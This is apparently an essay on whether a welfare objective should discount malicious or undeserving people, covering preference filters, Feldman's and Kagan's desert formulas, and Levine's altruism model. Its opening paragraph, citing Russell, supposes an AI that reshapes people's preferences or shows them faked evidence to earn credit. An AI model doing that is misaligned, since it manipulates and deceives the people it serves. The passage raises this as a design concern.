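Russell points out that an intelligent machine might deliberately change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, and that it can't avoid changing them to some degree, because it changes what people experience. Without a filter, a machine could earn credit by making people spiteful and then showing them faked evidence that their enemies were suffering. A filter would remove that credit, but it would also give the machine a reason to make Ben's tastes more innocent, since it could then get credit for satisfying them. Russell suggests that machines might learn which processes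 of change people find acceptable, such as travel or long reflection, but Ben might well refuse to let a machine improve his character.

Anger at wrongdoing raises a different difficulty. Suppose Ann wants a man to go to prison for beating up her brother. She wants him to fare worse, so her multiple for him is negative, and a simple filter would delete it. But her multiple depends on what he did. If she learned that the police had arrested the wrong man, she would stop wanting him to suffer, while a malicious person wouldn't care whether he was guilty.

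The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* distinguishes spite from punishing norm-breakers for an instrumental reason, such as deterrence. Ann's wish may be neither. When people choose how severe a punishment should be, they pay more attention to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will prevent future harm, and in economic games they take revenge on partners they will never meet again. Many people therefore seem to want suffering for its own sake, but only for the guilty.

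A designer could keep these conditional wishes and delete the unconditional ones. The objective would then favour punishment more strongly when more people were angry, and a murderer whose victim had no friends would count as less deserving of prison. Ng's rule seems better. It excludes everybody's wish for punishment, counts the distress of victims and their families, and otherwise justifies prison by deterrence and public safety. People who believe in retribution will find that inadequate, but they presumably don't think guilt depends on how many people are angry.

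### Smart's deluded sadist

The filters work most easily on desires. They have more trouble with pleasure, as an example from J. J. C. Smart's part of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973) shows. Imagine a universe that contains only one conscious being. He falsely believes that there are others and that they are in terrible torment, and the thought delights him. Smart compares this universe with an empty one, and with one whose only inhabitant has the same false belief but grieves over it. If we put the sadist's pleasure at 10 and the other being's grief at −10, a hedonist ranks the universes like this:

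Deluded sadist: 10

Nobody: 0

Deluded mourner: −10

Smart accepts this ranking because the sadist is happy and has nobody to harm. Moore, by contrast, had held that some pleasures are bad in themselves. Smart suspects that our disgust at the sadist comes from our experience of a universe in which sadists do harm. He compares it to the disgust a child would come to feel at the taste of cheese if he got an electric shock whenever he tasted it. Smart thinks we would feel more kindly toward sadists if their schemes always backfired and did a great deal of good.

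Harsanyi held that goodwill toward one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another, but his argument doesn't apply here because there is no other person. Deleting negative multiples of others' welfare doesn't help either, since there is no such welfare to multiply. The sadist's desire that people suffer isn't fulfilled. He only gets a pleasant feeling, which is part of his own welfare.

The same thing happens in the crowd example if each spectator gains 1 unit of enjoyment from watching. This enjoyment is part of their own welfare, so the total still rises by 50 after we set every multiple to 0. To remove it, we have to divide each person's welfare into an innocent part and a malicious part and add up only the innocent parts. This gives the right answer in Sen's example of the tax and the torture, where the sadist's welfare rises from 4 to 7 because he enjoys torturing someone. Without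 those 3 units, the torture scores 4 + 8 = 12, below both the tax (15) and the original state (14).

But if malicious pleasure is part of a person's welfare, ignoring it can conflict with the Pareto principle. Suppose Ann offers Ben a book about the sufferings of people who died long ago, in exchange for his coffee. The coffee is worth 1 to him and 0.5 to her, and the book, which she doesn't want, gives him 3 units of malicious pleasure. The trade makes Ann better off by 0.5 and Ben better off by 2. But the filtered objective leaves out Ben's pleasure in the book, so it counts a loss of 1 for him and a gain of 0.5 for Ann, and ranks the trade as a change for the worse.

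A defender of the filter could accept the conflict and say that Ben's extra pleasure is good for him but still shouldn't count, though the objective would then no longer be welfare-only. The defender could instead deny that Ben benefits. Law's *Evil pleasure* raises this question about the sadist, who either benefits from enjoying other people's pain or shows that people can gain satisfaction without gaining well-being. If Ben doesn't benefit from the book, the trade makes him worse off, and the filtered objective satisfies the Pareto principle. But this requires a theory of welfare on which three units of enjoyment can be worth nothing to the person who enjoys them.

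### Adjusting a pleasure for its object

Fred Feldman supplied a theory of this kind in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004). Feldman is a hedonist, but he thinks of pleasure as an attitude of enjoying something, more than as a bodily sensation. Every pleasure of this sort has an object, the state of affairs that the person enjoys. Feldman proposed to adjust a pleasure's value according to how far its object deserves to be enjoyed. In a simple version:

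Value of a pleasure = intensity × duration × d

Here d is high if the object is worth enjoying, such as a friend's recovery, and low if it is not, such as a stranger's agony. With d at 0, the deluded sadist's universe is worth 10 × 0 = 0, the same as the empty one. If d could go below zero, to −0.5 for example, his universe would be worth −5, and Moore would be right that the empty one is better. This holds even though the torments are imaginary, because he enjoys the idea of people in torment.

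This proposal works on felt pleasure, unlike a rule that deletes negative multiples. It also gives Ann's gloating the same low d as Ben's, whereas a proposal that adjusts for what the recipient deserves would treat the two differently.

It can be hard to say what the object of a pleasure is. One spectator at a bullfight may enjoy the matador's skill without thinking about the bull, while another enjoys the bull's pain. They might cheer at the same moments, and even they might not be sure which they are enjoying. Someone also has to choose the values of d. A designer who sets them low for cruelty could also set them low for gambling, pop music or another religion's festivals, and the welfare of people who like those things would then be counted as lower.

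In *Hedonic value*, Rachels (1998) rejects such adjustments and argues that pleasures have value even when people don't deserve them or take them in bad objects. A hedonist can defend this by pointing to how the pleasure feels. If the sadist's delight feels exactly like that of someone who wrongly thinks everyone is in paradise, it is odd to say that only one of them is having a good time. Feldman could reply that they enjoy different things and that a good life consists in more than how it feels from inside, but this gives up much of what made hedonism attractive.

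### Virtue as part of welfare

An older way to make character part of welfare is to say that being good is good for you. Plato thought that a just person has a harmonious soul and that an unjust person is in conflict with himself. Modern defenders often mention parents, who hope their children will be kind as well as happy, and seem to hope it for the children's own sake. They can also point to friendship, which most lists of what makes up welfare include. A person who would betray his friends as soon as it benefited him may not have real friendships.

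In *Does Moral Virtue Constitute a Benefit to the Agent?* (1996), the philosopher Brad Hooker argued against putting virtue on the list of things that make up a person's welfare. His test was whether we feel sorry for people who lack it. We feel sorry for someone who has gone through life without friends or without achieving anything. We may feel angry or disgusted at a successful, cheerful person who is immoral, but we don't usually feel sorry for them because they lack virtue. This suggests that we don't believe virtue is itself a benefit to the person who has it.

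The obvious reply is that anger interferes with sympathy. We might not feel sorry for a cruel man who lost his leg, but he is still worse off without it. This reply weakens the test but gives no reason to put virtue on the list. The example of parents is also inconclusive. They may want their children to be good because it is right, or because unkind people end up lonely, and neither reason implies that kindness is a benefit in itself.

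Suppose we put it on the list anyway. This helps with some earlier cases. When Ben tries to poison Ann and fails without her noticing, his attempt makes his own life worse, so Pareto indifference no longer forces us to rank that evening equally with one on which he made her ordinary tea. But most people think the attempt was bad because of what he was trying to do to Ann, and it seems perverse to count Ben as the victim.

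The change can also have the opposite effect from what its supporters want. Suppose Ann and Ben each have 9 units of welfare from everything except virtue, and Ann's kindness is worth another 7 to her. Her welfare is 16 and his is 9. One dose of medicine would give either of them 7 more:

| | Before | After the dose | Gain in total welfare | Gain in square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 16 | 23 | 7 | 4.8 − 4 = 0.8 |
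| Ben | 9 | 16 | 7 | 4 − 3 = 1 |

The total objective still ranks the options equally. The prioritarian objective now favors treating Ben, because his malice makes him worse off and so gives him a stronger claim. If a treatment could make him kind, both objectives would also count that as a benefit to him worth up to 7 units, as much as the medicine.

Virtue would favour Ann only if it multiplied the value of other goods instead of adding to it, so that the same relief was worth, say, 3.5 to Ben and 7 to her. That is hard to believe when the relief stops the same pain for the same length of time in both of them.

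### Whether people call the wicked happy

Some psychologists have studied whether ordinary people already think of happiness in moral terms. Researchers usually define happiness as a psychological state of frequent good feelings, few bad ones and high satisfaction with life. On this definition, a cruel person who feels good and likes his life is happy.

In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas, Mott and colleagues ran five studies to test whether people use the word this way. In most of them, participants read about someone's feelings and way of life, then judged how happy the person was. The life was morally good in one version and morally bad in another, and this difference affected people's answers. In the first study, the effect appeared among academic researchers as well as untrained participants, and even among people who study happiness.

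The second and third studies tested two possible explanations for the effect and found evidence against both. Participants might have wanted to deny bad people something good, or might have believed that the world is just and punishes bad people. Readers might also have doubted that an immoral person could feel so good. In one experiment in this line of research, 403 people recruited online read about someone who met the scientific definition of happiness, and researchers asked whether they accepted the description. Phillips and colleagues concluded that beliefs about the person's psychological state could not explain the effect. Their fifth study compared moral value with other kinds of value, and suggested that only moral value is part of the ordinary concept of happiness.

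Related work had found the same pattern for love. Participants read about a woman and rated, from 1 to 7, whether she was experiencing love and whether she was experiencing lust. They were more likely to say she loved the man if he was good than if he was bad, but his character did not significantly affect their answers about lust.

Other researchers doubt that morality is part of the concept of happiness. They point out that the early experiments described extreme wrongdoing, such as child abuse, which readers might take as a sign of inner turmoil whatever the story says about the person's feelings. Their own experiments used slavery and tribal warfare, where the wrongdoer's society approves and the victims are outsiders. For a large majority of participants, bad character had no effect on judgments of happiness or well-being, but it made them much less likely to say that the person had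 a good life. A study published by the Cognitive Science Society supports this view. It found that Americans think happiness requires inner harmony, but are willing to believe that a bad person can have it, and call that person happy when they do believe it.

The later experiments make the second interpretation more plausible, at least for well-being. People seem to count morality when they judge a whole life, but a good life can include things besides what is good for the person living it. Even if the first interpretation is correct, it is a claim about how people use the word "happy", and a philosopher who thinks that cruelty does not affect a person's welfare can reply that the word is misleading.

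Whether good people feel happier is a separate question. Psyche's *Are morally good people any happier or sadder than others* describes a study in which Americans each nominated two of the most moral people they knew, two of the least moral and two in between. The nominees rated their own well-being, and people who knew them rated their morality. Those rated more moral reported being happier. This finding is a good reason to raise kind children, but it doesn't make an hour of pain less bad for an unkind person.

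The experiments do matter for anyone who measures welfare by asking observers. If Ben's neighbours rate his happiness at 5 when his feelings would justify a 7, the data include their opinion of his character. This might still not affect who gets the medicine. If the neighbours deduct 2 points both before and after his treatment, his measured gain is the same as if they deducted nothing.

### Ben's innocent pleasures

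Suppose the dose is again worth 12 to Ben and 10 to Ann. If 3 of Ben's 12 units come from the pleasure of knowing that Ann has to go without, a filter that covers felt pleasure reduces his gain to 9, and Ann gets the dose. If all 12 come from the end of his pain, the filter removes nothing and Ben gets the dose, even though he may be just as malicious as in the first case.

Harsanyi intended this result when he excluded only the hostile part of a person from the moral community. Feldman's adjustment also counts Ben's relief in full, since relief from pain is as fitting for Ben to enjoy as for anyone else. The filters also leave Ben's hot baths, dinners and favourite songs at full value. Anyone who would still give the dose to Ann has to argue that Ben's relief counts for less because it is his.

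## Weighting welfare by desert

Before Fred Feldman proposed adjusting the value of pleasures for their objects, he developed a theory that adjusts the value of welfare for what people deserve. The theory, first published in 1995, keeps the utilitarian aim of maximising total value but lets a person's desert change how much their welfare adds to the total. Ben's relief can therefore count for less because of what he deserves.

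### Feldman's six principles

In *Adjusting utility for justice*, Feldman (1997) imagines a world of Haves and Have Nots. The Haves live pleasantly on goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots have suffered all their lives but are decent to everybody, including the Haves. You can give extra goods to either group, and the goods will produce the same amount of pleasure whichever you choose, so total pleasure gives you no reason to choose the Have Nots.

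Feldman's answer is that the value of a pleasure or pain depends on how much of it there is and how much the person deserves. Someone has positive desert if they deserve some pleasure, negative desert if they deserve some pain, and neutral desert if they deserve neither. Six principles cover the possible combinations:

| | Pleasure | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive desert | Better than usual | Worse than usual |
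| Neutral desert | Usual value | Usual value |
| Negative desert | Less good than usual | Less bad than usual |

Feldman lets many things affect desert. Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, lists moral worth, past effort, rights and legitimate claims, and whether someone has already had too much or too little pleasure. The Have Nots deserve more on all of these counts, so the example can't show how much their kindness alone matters. Ben could even deserve more than Ann if his life has been much harder.

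The simplest way to turn the principles into numbers is to multiply each person's welfare by a weight. Ann's weight might be 2 because she is kind, and Ben's 0.5 because he is malicious. A dose worth 10 to either of them would then add 20 to the total if Ann got it and 5 if Ben did. If the dose were still worth 10 to Ann, Ben would get it only if it were worth more than 40 to him.

The weights apply to pain as well. Ten more units of pain would count as a loss of 20 if Ann suffered them but only 5 if Ben did. A hospital that followed this rule would let Ben suffer 3 extra units to spare Ann 1, since it would count a loss of 1.5 for Ben and a gain of 2 for Ann. Many people who would give Ann the last dose would find that trade horrible.

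Multiplying each person's welfare by the level they deserve also favours the deserving however much they already have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jones, who deserves 20 units of welfare and has 100, and Smith, who deserves 10 and has none. Giving Jones 10 more units would add 200 to the total, while giving them to Smith would add only 100. But Jones already has five times what he deserves, so it is hard to see why desert should favour him.

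Feldman did not consistently multiply pleasure by desert. He wrote that someone who deserves 100 units of pleasure but gets only 1 has a life worth −49, even though the principle about positive desert implies that the one unit is worth more than usual. In 1997, Ingmar Persson explained the inconsistency by separating two ideas in Feldman's work. The "merit" idea is that pleasure is worth more when a more deserving person has it, and the "fit" idea is that what matters is how close people come to getting what they deserve. A theory that gives a mildly pleasant life a value of −49 is open to the charge in the title of Peter Vallentyne's 1995 reply to Feldman, "Taking Justice Too Seriously".

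### The peak

Shelly Kagan developed the fit idea in much more detail. *The Geometry of Desert* (Kagan 2005) starts with an explosion that injures two factory workers, Amos and Boris. There is one dose of painkiller. If neither man is to blame, we might as well toss a coin. But if Boris caused the explosion through negligence, most people would give the dose to Amos.

Unlike Boris, who helped to cause the injuries, Ben did nothing to make Ann ill. Someone could therefore give Amos priority over Boris and still toss a coin between Ann and Ben. Kagan assumes that virtue and vice determine what people deserve, but only as a placeholder for whatever the correct basis turns out to be.

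Kagan first tries weighting each person's welfare by a multiplier, such as 1 for the blameless, 0.8 for the slightly culpable and 0.3 for the very vicious. "Moderates", who think nobody deserves to suffer, don't allow multipliers below zero, but "retributivists" do. If the vicious Dorian has a multiplier of −0.3, every extra unit of suffering for him makes the world better, without limit, yet even retributivists think that at some point he has suffered enough.

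Kagan concludes that each person deserves a certain level of welfare, and that having less or more than this is worse from the standpoint of desert. On a graph with welfare on the horizontal axis and value on the vertical axis, this forms a mountain that peaks at the deserved level. More virtuous people deserve more welfare, so their peaks are further to the right. Moderates can accept this view as long as no one's deserved level of welfare is below zero.

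A simple formula combines this idea with the ordinary value of welfare:

Value of a life = w − k × |w − d|

Here w is the person's welfare, d is the level they deserve, and |w − d| is the gap between the two, whichever is larger. The number k sets how much the gap matters. Suppose Ann deserves 10, Ben deserves 2, and k is 0.5:

| | Ann | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets the dose | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 9 |
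| Ben gets the dose | 0 − 5 = −5 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 1 |

Each unit of welfare a person gains adds 1.5 to the total until they have what they deserve, and 0.5 after that. Ben would get the dose if it were worth more than 26 to him. The formula also stops favouring Ann once she has what she deserves. If she already had 100 and Ben had 0, ten more units would add 5 if she got them and 7 if he did.

Whether gains beyond desert raise or lower the total depends on k. Suppose k is 1.5, and Ann and Ben have exactly what they deserve, for a total of 12. A new treatment makes each of them better off by 1. Ann's life is now worth 11 − 1.5 = 9.5 and Ben's is worth 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, so the total falls to 11. This breaks the Pareto principle, and unlike in Adler's example of Sofia and Gabriel, nobody's desert has changed. If k is 1, as in the encyclopedia's version of the formula, gains beyond desert add nothing.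 If k is below 1, they always add something.

Even with k at 0.5, the formula can fail to favour Ann. If the dose is worth only 2 to either patient, it adds 3 whoever gets it, because neither would end up with more than they deserve. Kagan thinks this is a mistake. If we have to leave either a saint or a sinner 10 units short, we should choose the sinner, and if we have to give one of them 10 units too much, we should choose the saint. The left side of the mountain should therefore be steeper for more virtuous people, and the right side gentler. Kagan calls this "bell motion", because the mountains swing like bells as virtue changes. We could add it to the formula by setting k for shortfalls at 0.8 for Ann and 0.2 for Ben. A dose worth 2 would then add 3.6 for Ann and 2.4 for Ben.

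### Doing better than Ben

So far, what Ann should have does not depend on how Ben is doing. Kagan calls this noncomparative or absolute desert, and thinks there is also comparative desert, which concerns how people fare relative to each other. Suppose Ben deserves 2 but has 12, and we can't change that. Ann deserves 10 and has 10. Absolute desert gives us no reason to make Ann better off, since she already has what she deserves. But she is kinder than Ben and worse off, so comparative desert favours giving her more.

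On the popular view, people should have welfare in proportion to what they deserve. If Ann deserves five times as much as Ben and he has 12, she should have 60. Kagan shows that this rule fails when someone deserves zero or less. If Ben deserves 0 and has 0, any level of welfare for Ann fits the ratio, even misery. If Ben is malicious and deserves −10, Ann deserves 20, and Ben is only at −5, the ratio puts Ann at 10, half of what she deserves, because Ben is suffering less than he deserves.

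Kagan's replacement compares how far value drops from each person's peak. If Ben has more than he deserves, Ann should also have more than she deserves, by enough that the drop from her peak equals the drop from his. In the last example, this would put Ann above 20. With bell motion, she would need more than 5 extra units to match Ben's drop, because her mountain slopes down more gently past the peak.

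Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, doubts that we need comparative desert. In one example, two criminals are equally vicious, but one has escaped to a life of luxury in the Caribbean while the other is in prison, serving too short a sentence. Comparative desert seems to give us a reason to free the prisoner and send him to the Caribbean with a million dollars. People who believe in retribution will not like this. People who think extra welfare always makes an outcome better already have a reason to help the prisoner, so comparative desert adds nothing for them.

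The first half of this argument is stronger than the second. Kagan can reply that comparative desert is only one consideration, and that others outweigh it here. Even if extra welfare is always an improvement, we may have to choose who gets it. We could then use comparative desert to decide between giving Ann five units and giving somebody else six.

### Choosing a formula

In 1997, Erik Carlson proposed two tests for any theory meant to make utilitarianism just. If there is exactly enough welfare to give everyone what they deserve, the theory should rank doing so as best. And if everyone deserves the same, it should rank equal shares as the best way to divide a fixed total.

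Multiplying welfare by a desert weight fails the first test. Suppose 12 units are to be divided between Ann, who deserves 10, and Ben, who deserves 2. If Ann's weight is 2 and Ben's is 0.5, the total is 21 when each gets what they deserve and 24 when Ann gets everything. The fit formula passes the first test but fails the second. If two patients each deserve 10 units and only 10 are available, the total is 5 whether they get 5 each or one gets all 10.

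In Carlson's own formula, if welfare is at least the deserved level, the value of a life is the deserved level plus the excess raised to a power below 1. Otherwise, it is the deserved level minus the shortfall raised to a power above 1. With powers of ½ and 2, equal shares for the two patients give 2 × (10 − 25) = −30, while giving everything to one gives 10 + (10 − 100) = −80. Equal shares are now better because large shortfalls count for so much.

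But the life of someone who deserves 10 and has 6 is now worth 10 − 16 = −6, so adding this fairly happy person makes the world worse. The formula also goes wrong when the gaps between welfare and desert are small. If Ann has 10.5 and Ben has 1.5, the total is 10.7 + 1.75 = 12.45, which is more than the 12 they get when each has exactly what they deserve. Restricting welfare to whole numbers mostly solves this, but a gap of 1 still causes ties, since 1 raised to any power is 1.

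Arrhenius took a different approach in the 2006 paper and looked for conditions that a good formula should meet. The value of a life is its welfare plus a separate value for fit, which has to satisfy two conditions:

- For people who deserve the same, fit is better when the gap is smaller, and a surplus is as bad for fit as a shortfall of the same size.
- For people who deserve the same, closing a gap by a given amount matters more when the gap is larger.

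These conditions are enough to pass both of Carlson's tests. Every division of a fixed total contains the same welfare, so only fit can make one better than another. By the first condition, fit is best when everyone has what they deserve. To see why the conditions also favor equal shares for equally deserving people, suppose two people each deserve 10, one has 3 and the other has 0, and we have 3 units to give. Raising one person from 0 to 3 reduces a larger gap than raising the other from 3 to 6, so fit is better when both have 3 than when one has 6 and the other 0. In larger groups, Arrhenius repeats this step for pairs of people until everyone has the same amount.

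However, both conditions apply only to people who deserve the same amount, so they don't settle whether Ann or Ben should get the dose. Arrhenius considers extending them to people with different deserts but finds problems with each version. Suppose one person deserves 8, another deserves 4, and there are 6 units to share. If equal gaps between what people get and what they deserve matter equally, the best split is 5 and 1, which gives the first person more than half of what they deserve and the second a quarter. A split of 4 and 2 gives each of them half and seems fairer. But a rule based on fractions has the same problem as Kagan's ratios when someone deserves zero, because what they get can't be expressed as a fraction of zero.

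Skow (2011), in *How to adjust utility for desert*, complains of having too many functions that fit our rough ideas about desert, and defends one of them. It uses the natural logarithm, which rises more and more slowly:

Value of a life = d × ln[(e/2) × (1 + w/d)]

The formula includes the constant e, about 2.718, so that if someone gets exactly the welfare they deserve, the value of their life equals that welfare. Extra welfare always adds value, so the formula respects the Pareto principle as long as desert stays fixed, but each extra unit adds less than the last. The formula also divides any total in proportion to desert, giving the 4 and 2 that seemed fair. For Ann and Ben, with deserved levels of 10 and 2, treating Ann gives about 10.6 and treating Ben about 7.3.

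This is the most attractive of the formulas, but Skow meant it only for people whose welfare and deserved welfare are both positive, so it doesn't address whether anyone deserves to suffer. None of the formulas shows where numbers like Ann's 10 and Ben's 2 come from. Arrhenius points out that nobody has shown how to get from a ranking of people by merit to the amount of welfare each deserves.

### Large populations

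Feldman hoped his theory would also solve a problem about population size. Total utilitarianism implies what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any number of people with excellent lives, some much larger number of people with lives barely worth living would be better.

On Feldman's figures, someone who deserves 100 units of pleasure and gets 100 has a life worth 200, so ten billion such lives are worth 2 trillion. If people deserve 100 but get only 1, each life is worth −49, so no number of these lives can be worth more than the ten billion. But this depends on how much people deserve. Someone who deserves 1 and gets 1 has a life worth 2, so a billion billion such lives are worth two billion billion, far more than 2 trillion.

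Feldman's defenders could insist that everybody deserves a good life just for being a person. But then creating people with modest lives that are worth living can be worse than creating someone who suffers. Suppose everyone deserves 100, and use the fit formula with k at 0.5. One new person with a welfare of −10 adds −10 − 55 = −65. Two new people with a welfare of 1 each add 2 × (1 − 49.5) = −97. Arrhenius had concluded in earlier work that Feldman's theory is unsatisfactory for comparing populations.

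### Making people less deserving

If the gap between welfare and desert is bad, we can close it by changing either what people have or what they deserve. Arrhenius calls this consequence "quite shattering" for theories based only on the size of the gap. Suppose Ann has 10 units of welfare but deserves 20. With k at 0.5, we subtract 5 for the gap, so her life is worth 10 − 5 = 5. If we corrupt her until she deserves only 10, the gap disappears and her life is worth 10, which means we have improved the world by making her a worse person.

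Carlson's formula has the same defect, but Skow's does not. Under Skow's formula, if Ann's welfare is 10, her life is worth about 14.2 when she deserves 20 and 10 when she deserves 10, so corrupting her makes things worse.

A similar objection still applies to Skow, though. Skarsaune, in *Deservingness Transfers*, imagines two people stranded on an island, Happy Nasty and Unhappy Nice. We can't change their welfare, but we can get an improving book to Nasty in a way that unavoidably gets a corrupting one to Nice. Skow's formula gives these values:

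| | Nasty, with welfare of 10 | Nice, with welfare of 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Deserves 1: 2.7 | Deserves 10: 4.0 | 6.7 |
| After | Deserves 2: 4.2 | Deserves 9: 3.7 | 7.9 |

The books raise the total by 1.2. Giving Nice one more unit of welfare instead would bring the total to only 7.6. So the formula ranks making a good, unhappy person morally worse above making her happier.

Richard Arneson replies that virtue has value of its own, so we shouldn't destroy it to make welfare fit desert better. That answers Arrhenius's example but not this one, because Nasty gains as much desert as Nice loses. A defender could instead add a rule against deliberately corrupting people, but would then need to explain why there are no similar rules against lying or stealing. They would also have given up the view that we should simply bring about the best outcome. Counting corruption as bad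 in itself would not be enough either. Parents and teachers would still have a reason to work harder on the character of naturally cheerful children than of gloomy ones, because the cheerful ones will be happier whether they deserve it or not.

Skarsaune's objection is serious for a planner who can influence character, as a school or a television channel can. It matters much less for a doctor with one dose of medicine, who cannot change Ann's or Ben's character.

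### If Ben could not help it

Ben may be malicious because his parents beat him, and Ann may be kind because hers were patient. Philosophers call it moral luck when things outside a person's control affect how we judge them morally. If Ben did not choose his character, it seems unfair to make him wait for pain relief because of it.

John Rawls and others have held that a person can deserve something only because of features for which they are responsible. Feldman rejects this. In his examples, diners who fall ill from spoiled food deserve compensation, though they are not responsible for having eaten it, and someone who has been insulted deserves an apology. These examples are convincing, but they show only that bad luck can make people deserve more. Someone could accept them and still deny that it can make Ben deserve less. Feldman has another reply, since he counts a lack of past pleasure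 in a person's favour. Ben's wretched childhood would then lower his desert by making him malicious and raise it by making him unhappy.

To keep luck from affecting how much welfare people deserve, Arneson bases desert on conscientiousness, which means trying to find out what is right and then trying to do it. But upbringing affects conscientiousness too, so he counts only the part that comes from a person's own uncaused free will. If uncaused free will doesn't exist but some weaker kind is enough for responsibility, he would accept that we can influence what other people deserve. If nobody is responsible for anything, he would give up desert.

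Skarsaune shows that this view leads to odd results. In one example, two people are stranded on separate islands. One is a Nazi who has sincerely tried to work out what is right and got it terribly wrong. The other, like the film character Forrest Gump, is spontaneously kind but never thinks about right and wrong. If we can send a hammock and a mosquito net to only one of them, Arneson's view favours the Nazi. On this view, if Ann's kindness came as easily to her as Gump's, she might also have no better claim to the medicine than Ben.

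A less extreme view adjusts desert for how hard it is for someone to be good. We might give Ben some credit if he had to struggle to be even as decent as he is. In ordinary life, we can admire Gump's kindness while doubting that he deserves much credit for it, but a formula has to combine these judgments into a single number for how much welfare he deserves. A hospital also has no way to measure how hard each patient had found it to be good, which the number would depend on.

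Others would say that Ben's malice is still his own, whatever caused it, because it reflects what he wants and enjoys. That may justify resenting him, but it seems a weaker reason to leave him in pain, particularly if anyone with his childhood would have turned out the same.

### Deserved suffering

We can put Ben behind Ann without wanting him to suffer. A moderate would treat Ann first and then give Ben any dose that was left, while a retributivist might withhold it from him.

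In the fit formula, the choice depends on k. Suppose Ben is so vicious that he deserves −10:

| Ben's welfare | Value with k = 0.5 | Value with k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | 0 − 15 = −15 |
| −10 | −10 − 0 = −10 | −10 − 0 = −10 |
| −20 | −20 − 5 = −25 | −20 − 15 = −35 |

With k at 0.5, Ben's life has a higher value when he feels no pain, even though he deserves some. With k at 1.5, its value is highest at −10, so curing him would make the world worse. Any k that gives this second result also breaks the Pareto principle, so someone who uses this formula cannot hold both that Ben's suffering improves the world and that a gain for everyone always does.

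Kagan's peak sets a limit on deserved suffering, which answers one common worry about retribution, that it has none. At −20, Ben suffers too much. But the best available score is still −10, so the formula treats deserved suffering as the least bad result, while some retributivists think it is positively good. Kagan leaves open whether getting what one deserves is good in itself or only removes something bad.

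Arrhenius reports Hurka's objection that Feldman's theory makes deserved pain simply good, so we ought to feel only pleasure when someone is justly punished. Hurka thinks we should feel satisfaction that justice is being done, mixed with sorrow at the pain. A formula that gives welfare and fit separate values accounts for this mixed response better, because the pain still counts against the punishment. Arrhenius does not consider the objection decisive. A follower of Feldman can say that the punishment is good for the world and still be sorry that it is bad for the person.

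The case for retribution rests mainly on examples in which a murderer lives happily for decades and is never punished. Many people find this terrible, and not only because others might follow his example. But the moderate can explain much of this reaction by pointing out that the murderer has far more than he deserves and his victims had far less. The retributivist's conclusion also requires that the murderer's pain would be an improvement even if it helped nobody, and the examples rarely isolate that question.

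### Infants and animals

Babies and dogs cannot be virtuous or malicious, so if desert depends only on virtue and vice, both have neutral desert. On Feldman's principles, the pleasures and pains of beings with neutral desert have their usual value. With a weight of 1, a dog's pain would matter less than Ann's but more than Ben's. In 2021, Jean-Paul Vessel used Feldman's theory to compare the moral claims of people and animals.

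The fit formula needs more care with beings who deserve nothing, such as babies. If their deserved level is set at 0, as seems natural, the formula treats all their happiness as undeserved. Suppose a baby and Ben both need the dose, which would raise either of them from 0 to 10. With k at 0.5 and Ben deserving 2, treating the baby gives 5 − 1 = 4 and treating Ben gives 0 + 6 = 6, where the first term is the baby's and the second is Ben's. The formula therefore ranks treating Ben higher.

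One way to avoid this unwelcome result is to leave out the fit term for beings who aren't responsible and count only their welfare. Treating the baby then gives 10 − 1 = 9, against 6 for treating Ben. Between Ann and the baby, Ann would get the dose, by 10 to 5.

Feldman's broad view of desert offers another solution. A sick child deserves care, and perhaps every sentient being deserves a decent life until it does something to forfeit part of it. If babies and dogs deserve 10, they have the same claim to the dose as Ann, despite her kindness, and only Ben's claim is weaker. Kagan's earlier multipliers work this way, starting at 1 for the blameless and going down from there, although he mentions that very virtuous people might have more than 1. This version avoids the unpleasant idea that a baby should wait for pain relief because somebody else has been good.

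The line between responsible and other beings is also blurred. A six-year-old who bullies smaller children understands some of what he is doing. If the line were sharp, he would lose part of his claim to medicine on the day he crossed it. A defender could avoid this by multiplying the fit term by a person's degree of responsibility, from 0 for a baby to 1 for an adult. Suppose the boy deserves 2, has a welfare of 10 and is half responsible. His life is then worth 10 − 2 = 8, compared with 10 − 4 = 6 for an equally cruel adult with the same welfare.

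## Concern that depends on others' motives and intentions

A desert formula can't favour Ann until someone has decided how much welfare she and Ben deserve. Economists and game theorists have instead modelled one person's concern for another as rising or falling with the other's own attitude. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player with this kind of concern can cooperate with kind partners and defect against malicious ones, which a player with a fixed caring coefficient can't do.

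### Levine's formula

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each person a number a between −1 and 1, which is positive for altruistic people, 0 for selfish people and negative for spiteful ones. Person i maximises their own payoff plus everyone else's, with each other person j's payoff multiplied by:

Weight on j = (aᵢ + λaⱼ) / (1 + λ)

The number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, sets how much the other person's attitude matters. With λ at 0, the weight is an ordinary fixed coefficient. Suppose λ is 0.5, and a doctor with an a of 0.3 is dealing with Ann, whose a is 0.6, and Ben, whose a is −0.9:

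Weight on Ann = (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) / 1.5 = 0.4

Weight on Ben = (0.3 − 0.5 × 0.9) / 1.5 = −0.1

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, cooperating is the better choice if the weight on the other player is above 1/3. So the doctor would cooperate with Ann and defect against Ben.

The negative weight protects the doctor from exploitation, but it also makes the doctor withhold medicine that will then go to waste. Giving Ben a spare dose worth 10 to him would lower the doctor's utility by 1, even if nobody else wanted it. A kinder doctor, with an a of 0.6, would have a weight of 0.1 on Ben and would give him the dose. So whether Ben gets it depends on the doctor's temperament.

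Levine's players care whether their opponents are nice people, not whether they play fairly, which avoids having to define fair play for every possible game. An opponent's actions matter only as evidence of their altruism coefficient, a.

### Spite in the ultimatum game

Levine estimated these numbers mainly from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. The data came from the last of ten rounds in an experiment run in four countries:

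| Proposer's demand | Share of proposals | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| About $5 | 28% | 100% |
| About $6 | 52% | 82% |
| About $7 or more | 20% | 65% |

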